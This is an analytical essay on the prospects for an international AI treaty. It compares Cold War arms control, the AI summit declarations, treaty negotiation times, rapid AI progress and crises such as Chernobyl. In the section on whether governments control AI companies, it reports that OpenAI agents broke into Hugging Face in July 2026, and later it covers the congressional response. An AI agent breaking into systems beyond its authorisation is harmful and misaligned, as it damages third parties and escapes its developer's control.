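The annual reviews continued even as relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. That is an official's impression, not a measured effect, and either navy may have become more careful for other reasons. The agreement also failed to prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

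The hotline and naval agreements each came just before a much deeper agreement, which makes them look more influential than they were. The superpowers had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and they signed the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere on 5 August 1963, before the hotline was working. They signed their first limits on strategic missiles the day after the naval agreement, following more than two years of separate talks. In each case, the same improvement in relations probably produced both the smaller agreement and the deeper one. The naval agreement did lead to similar ones, including a British–Soviet version in 1986, but the superpowers never agreed on a general limit on their navies.

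The naval agreement is the better model for AI because it specified what each side had to do, and each side could see the result. It is an imperfect precedent because AI incidents can be harder to attribute. A captain knows whose ship nearly hit his, but a hospital whose computers fail may not know that an AI agent caused the failure, or whose agent it was.

### Declarations at the AI summits

Non-binding texts on AI have attracted signatures easily. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, count 193 countries supporting UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but only 18 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's binding convention as of March 2026. Four summits between 2023 and 2026 also produced declarations.

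| Summit | Who signed | Who held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power | An international scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China | No shared risk thresholds by the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States and Britain | Mainly voluntary projects |
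| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No major AI power | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools and resources |

The scientific report is the action most clearly traceable to a government promise. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The ministers in Seoul had also hoped to develop proposals for thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none.

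Companies made the most specific promise. At Seoul, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit, and four more joined later. The evaluator METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. Some of the companies behind them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published a framework before Seoul, so the commitment can't have caused those. It is more likely to have influenced the companies that had no framework, several of which published one shortly before the deadline.

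### Whether small steps lead to a treaty

Supporters of small steps argue that governments need practice before they can do anything harder. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case in *Before the first AI crisis* and call for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the September summit but valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

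The best support for this view comes from European security in the Cold War. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not legally binding, 35 states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. The Stockholm agreement of 1986, which also needed no ratification, lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to six weeks, and let states inspect manoeuvres on one another's territory with no right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise in 1987, a few months before the superpowers signed the INF Treaty, which allowed much more intrusive inspections. The smaller steps taken between 1975 and 1986 had given officials rules to build on. But Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, and without him the Soviet Union might well have kept refusing inspectors.

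The opposing worry is that a small agreement relieves the pressure for a larger one. The usual example is the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, though it was itself a treaty. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and testing moved underground. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests took another 33 years.

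Something similar could have happened in September 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk, called for stricter regulation of frontier development in the weeks before the summit. It also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued this would require cooperation with China. The dialogue let both governments announce a response without restricting any developer.

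Yet relieving pressure does harm only if the pressure would have produced something better, and there is little sign that it would have. Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy", and was still reluctant in September to add guardrails. No treaty was close, so the dialogue probably did very little harm, and a working incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The risk will grow if a later government is ready to negotiate a cap and the dialogue becomes a reason to delay.

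Unlike the 2026 dialogue, Helsinki gave each side a small duty with a set date that the others could see it perform. The two governments could do the same for AI by notifying each other before any training run above a set size, as Scher and colleagues propose for an early stage of their plan to reach a cap. A notice could leave out the model's design and purpose. Each side could check the other's notices against its own satellite images and intelligence on the other's data centres, and would learn whether the other tells the truth about its training before either had to give up any training.

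## How far the record of past treaties applies to AI

Anyone who predicts the fate of an AI agreement from past treaties has to assume four things:

1. Governments have much the same reasons to join or stay out as they had with other treaties.
2. AI changes slowly enough for a treaty to keep up with it.
3. Governments control the conduct that the treaty limits.
4. Governments want roughly the same things at the end of the negotiations as at the start.

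All four are partly wrong for frontier AI, but they don't all bias the forecast in the same direction.

### Whether the incentives are alike

Most statistical studies of treaties cover human rights, the environment and trade. A state that keeps its promise not to torture loses nothing when a rival breaks the same promise, but a state that stops training frontier models could lose a great deal if its rival continues. A forecast for a compute cap based on averages from these studies is therefore too optimistic. The averages are a better guide to a general AI convention, which does not restrict competition between states to develop frontier models.

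Nuclear treaties look like a closer match because they limited something that could decide a conflict. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of which point out that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could cause harm on a global scale. Both also depend on a scarce physical input, fissile material for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. However, anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which nobody can do with a bomb. AI also has uses across the whole economy, so a state that accepted a cap on AI would give up better models for its hospitals and factories as well as its army, whereas a state that gave up nuclear weapons could keep its power stations. For this reason, even predictions based on nuclear treaties would be too optimistic.

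Hatz replies to critics that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even when the two differ. The comparison gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, shows them what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't justify using it to forecast. The speed at which states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence of how quickly they would join an AI agreement only if similar factors drive both decisions.

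The Baruch Plan of 1946 shows how much the balance between rivals matters. The United States proposed that an international body control the world's fissile material and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT, 22 years later, became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

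AI rivals might not have to wait for that balance. If leaders came to believe that an uncontrolled model would endanger whichever country built it, both sides would be vulnerable however large the American lead, and the nuclear record would be too pessimistic a guide. So far governments do not share that belief. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the disagreement over AI's dangers with the reaction to Hiroshima.

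### Whether treaties can keep pace with AI

*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) collects figures on how long past agreements took. Some come from *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011), a study of 168 negotiations.

| Type of agreement | Average time in years |
|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 3.4 |
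| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer NPT members | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 3.2 |

Guest's weighted average is 4.5 years. But the figure for inspection agreements runs from when a country joined the NPT until inspections took legal effect, while the other figures stop at signature. Without the inspection figure, the same weights give 3.3 years. Guest forecasts that a US–China agreement on training runs would take about four years, with a range of two to eight, counted from when officials and the public become seriously alarmed.

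Agreements can also take years to come into force after they are signed. From the start of talks, US trade deals took an average of 18 months to sign and 45 months to implement, according to Freund and McDaniel's data in Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025). Governments negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention for about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), and it cannot take effect before 2027.

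AI progress is meanwhile speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The table shows how many years of progress at the earlier pace would occur during a negotiation.

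| Process | Actual time | At 1.3 times the pace | At twice | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on the Council of Europe convention | 2 years | 2.6 | 4 | 6 |
| US trade deal, start of talks to implementation | 3.75 years | 4.9 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| Guest's forecast for a US–China agreement | 4 years | 5.2 | 8 | 12 |

These figures are rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate covers one company and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But the table assumes a constant pace, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR tentatively estimates that AI itself causes about 80% of the speed-up, so better models could raise the pace again.

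Past averages may still understate how fast governments can act, because most of those negotiations were not emergencies. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones, as Fearon's bargaining model would predict. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose) found that, across 88 regional trade agreements, talks took longer when more countries took part. Together, these results suggest that a short-term cap between two states would be quicker to negotiate. But *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* links deeper trade agreements to longer negotiations and slower ratification, and a cap would be very deep.

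The larger problem is that a treaty could be out of date by the time it takes effect. Some terms would age much faster than others:

| Term | What would make it obsolete | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap in FLOP | Better training methods | A year or two |
| Limit based on tests of ability | Models outgrow the tests | Perhaps less than a year |
| Register of large groups of chips | Dangerous training on groups too small to register | Several years |
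| Duty to report training runs or incidents | Little, if the wording is general | Decades |
| Procedure for changing the numbers | Disagreement among members | As long as members cooperate |

These lifetimes are our estimates. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues assume, after four years of negotiation a training run at the cap would achieve what took 81 times as much compute when the talks began.

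Limits based on ability may become outdated even faster. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of coding tasks AI could complete doubled about every three and a half months among models from 2024 and 2025. At that rate, if a limit were set at one-hour tasks when those were the longest AI could complete, AI could complete tasks more than 100 times as long two years later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

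A treaty can put its duties and procedures in the main text and its numbers in an annex that members can change quickly. This works only if members agree on what the numbers are meant to achieve. Governments needed separate treaties on nuclear testing and proliferation, but *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that the aim of avoiding nuclear war guided all of them. Governments have no comparable shared aim for AI.

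### Whether governments control what AI companies do

Governments ran the weapons programmes that most arms control treaties limited, whereas private companies build frontier AI. States often carry out treaties by regulating companies, which makes this difference less of an obstacle. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty bans.

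Passing a domestic law to carry out a treaty takes time. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998, and American chemical companies began making the required declarations only in 2000. A similar three-year delay would make a compute cap almost useless, so Congress would need to pass the domestic law alongside the treaty.

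The environmental record is too pessimistic a guide to AI in one respect. The North Sea countries' nitrogen target depended on thousands of farmers, whereas the United States would have to supervise only a few frontier developers, whose data centres are hard to hide from their own government.

Governments' willingness to bind AI developers is more doubtful than their ability to do so. During talks on the Council of Europe convention, the United States, which has the most important developers, was among the countries least willing to bind them. It and its non-European allies pushed for the clause that lets governments choose other measures for private companies. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* reports that without this clause, negotiators risked an American withdrawal from the talks.

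A company may also fail to control its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A cap on training avoids part of this problem, because people still decide whether to start a large training run. A treaty on how finished models behave would require companies to guarantee something they can't yet reliably deliver. Private ownership mostly makes the forecast for a cap less certain, but a forecast for rules on models' behaviour is too optimistic if it relies on treaties about weapons that stayed where governments put them.

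### What a crisis can change

Ratification studies mostly explain governments' decisions with traits that change slowly, such as wealth, alliances and type of government, but a disaster can change their goals within days.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*).

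This was possible partly because the convention needed the consent of only three states, which could give it by signature alone, and three did so on the day it opened. Drafters could also start from the voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in 1985. When the convention entered into force, it bound only the states that had consented, and the United States did not ratify until 1988. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

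It also required very little of states. Under the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), a state must tell affected countries "forthwith" about an accident, give details such as its time and place, and keep a contact point available at all hours. The convention has no inspections or penalties and sets no safety standard for reactors. A state can opt out of binding dispute settlement, and reporting is voluntary for accidents outside the convention's list of facilities and activities.

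The convention usefully defines a reportable accident by its effects, not by the reactor's design. The duty applies when a release crosses a border, or may do so, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". That wording still applies after forty years of engineering changes, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the state that had the accident. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and no government reported an accident. Because the levels outside Russia were low, Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

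Agreements that required more took much longer, even after a crisis:

| Crisis | Agreement | Time to agreed text | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Early notification of accidents | 5 months | 6 months |
| Tanker accidents near the United States, winter of 1976–77 | Stricter rules for the design of oil tankers | About 14 months | Nearly 7 years |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections | About 6 years | Varies by state |
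| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | 10 years |

Even the Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on states reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen it, but a 2015 conference rejected the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. We chose these cases because an agreement followed, so they can't show how often a crisis produces one. They suggest that a crisis can produce a fast agreement or a moderately deep one, but seldom one that is both.

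Hiroshima, the extreme case, was a far greater shock than Chernobyl and led to a much deeper proposal, the Baruch Plan, which failed. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years 1944 to 1951, when officials seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up the American nuclear monopoly.

The response to the Hugging Face break-in has so far been mostly domestic. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, then chaired a hearing and argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. But senators disagreed about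 whether slowing AI would hand China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Fallout from Chernobyl landed on countries that had no say over Soviet reactors, and only the Soviet government could have warned them. The break-in, by contrast, harmed a company based in New York, so American courts and legislators could respond without any other country's agreement. Leicht argues more generally in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States has little interest in an AI treaty because it could make most of the changes it wanted through its own institutions.

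Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The incident channel that followed is weaker than the 1986 convention because the two governments have not defined what counts as an incident.

Assuming stable preferences therefore makes the forecast too pessimistic about a reporting agreement after a serious cross-border accident. For a cap, the bias is smaller and could reverse, since an event that shows how powerful AI is might persuade some leaders to race harder. Guest's personal estimate is about a 40% chance that Washington and Beijing would negotiate seriously, even if the public and officials were alarmed and there was strong campaigning for an agreement.

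A crisis leaves little time for drafting, so governments that want more than a duty to report should write the stricter text beforehand. The IAEA's guidelines attracted little attention in 1985, but negotiators used them as a starting point a year later.

### What the data leave out

Great powers have made very few agreements to limit their own most important weapons. Washington and Moscow have concluded fewer than ten strategic nuclear agreements, and the United States and China have never concluded a bilateral arms control treaty. If eight agreements took an average of 3.4 years, with a standard deviation of two years (an invented figure), the 95% range for the next one would run from almost no time to more than eight years. The real uncertainty is greater, because the same two governments negotiated all the agreements and each built on the last. A precise forecast from such a small sample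 would be misleading, though not clearly biased.

Treaties on technologies that people are still inventing are also rare. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan declined to sign when other states renewed the ban in 1907. Most of the treaties in the statistical studies cover things whose uses were already well understood, such as refrigerants, so forecasts based on them are too hopeful about a lasting AI limit. States might likewise decline to renew Finke's proposed five-year cap if they discover during those years how much they want what they gave up. Early uncertainty can also make agreement easier, but less so in AI, where both governments know who is ahead.

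The hardest gap to fill concerns agreements that nobody concluded or even proposed. Guest searched for data on what share of proposed agreements governments eventually make, and is more than 90% confident that no good dataset exists. The averages for negotiating time therefore include only successes. If five of ten negotiations end in a treaty after three years and the other five never end, the average is three years, but a government starting talks has only an even chance of getting a treaty. Anyone who uses these averages to predict the prospects of a compute cap will be too optimistic. But the absence of a similar treaty doesn't prove that one is impossible, because nobody knows how many of the missing agreements governments seriously tried to reach.
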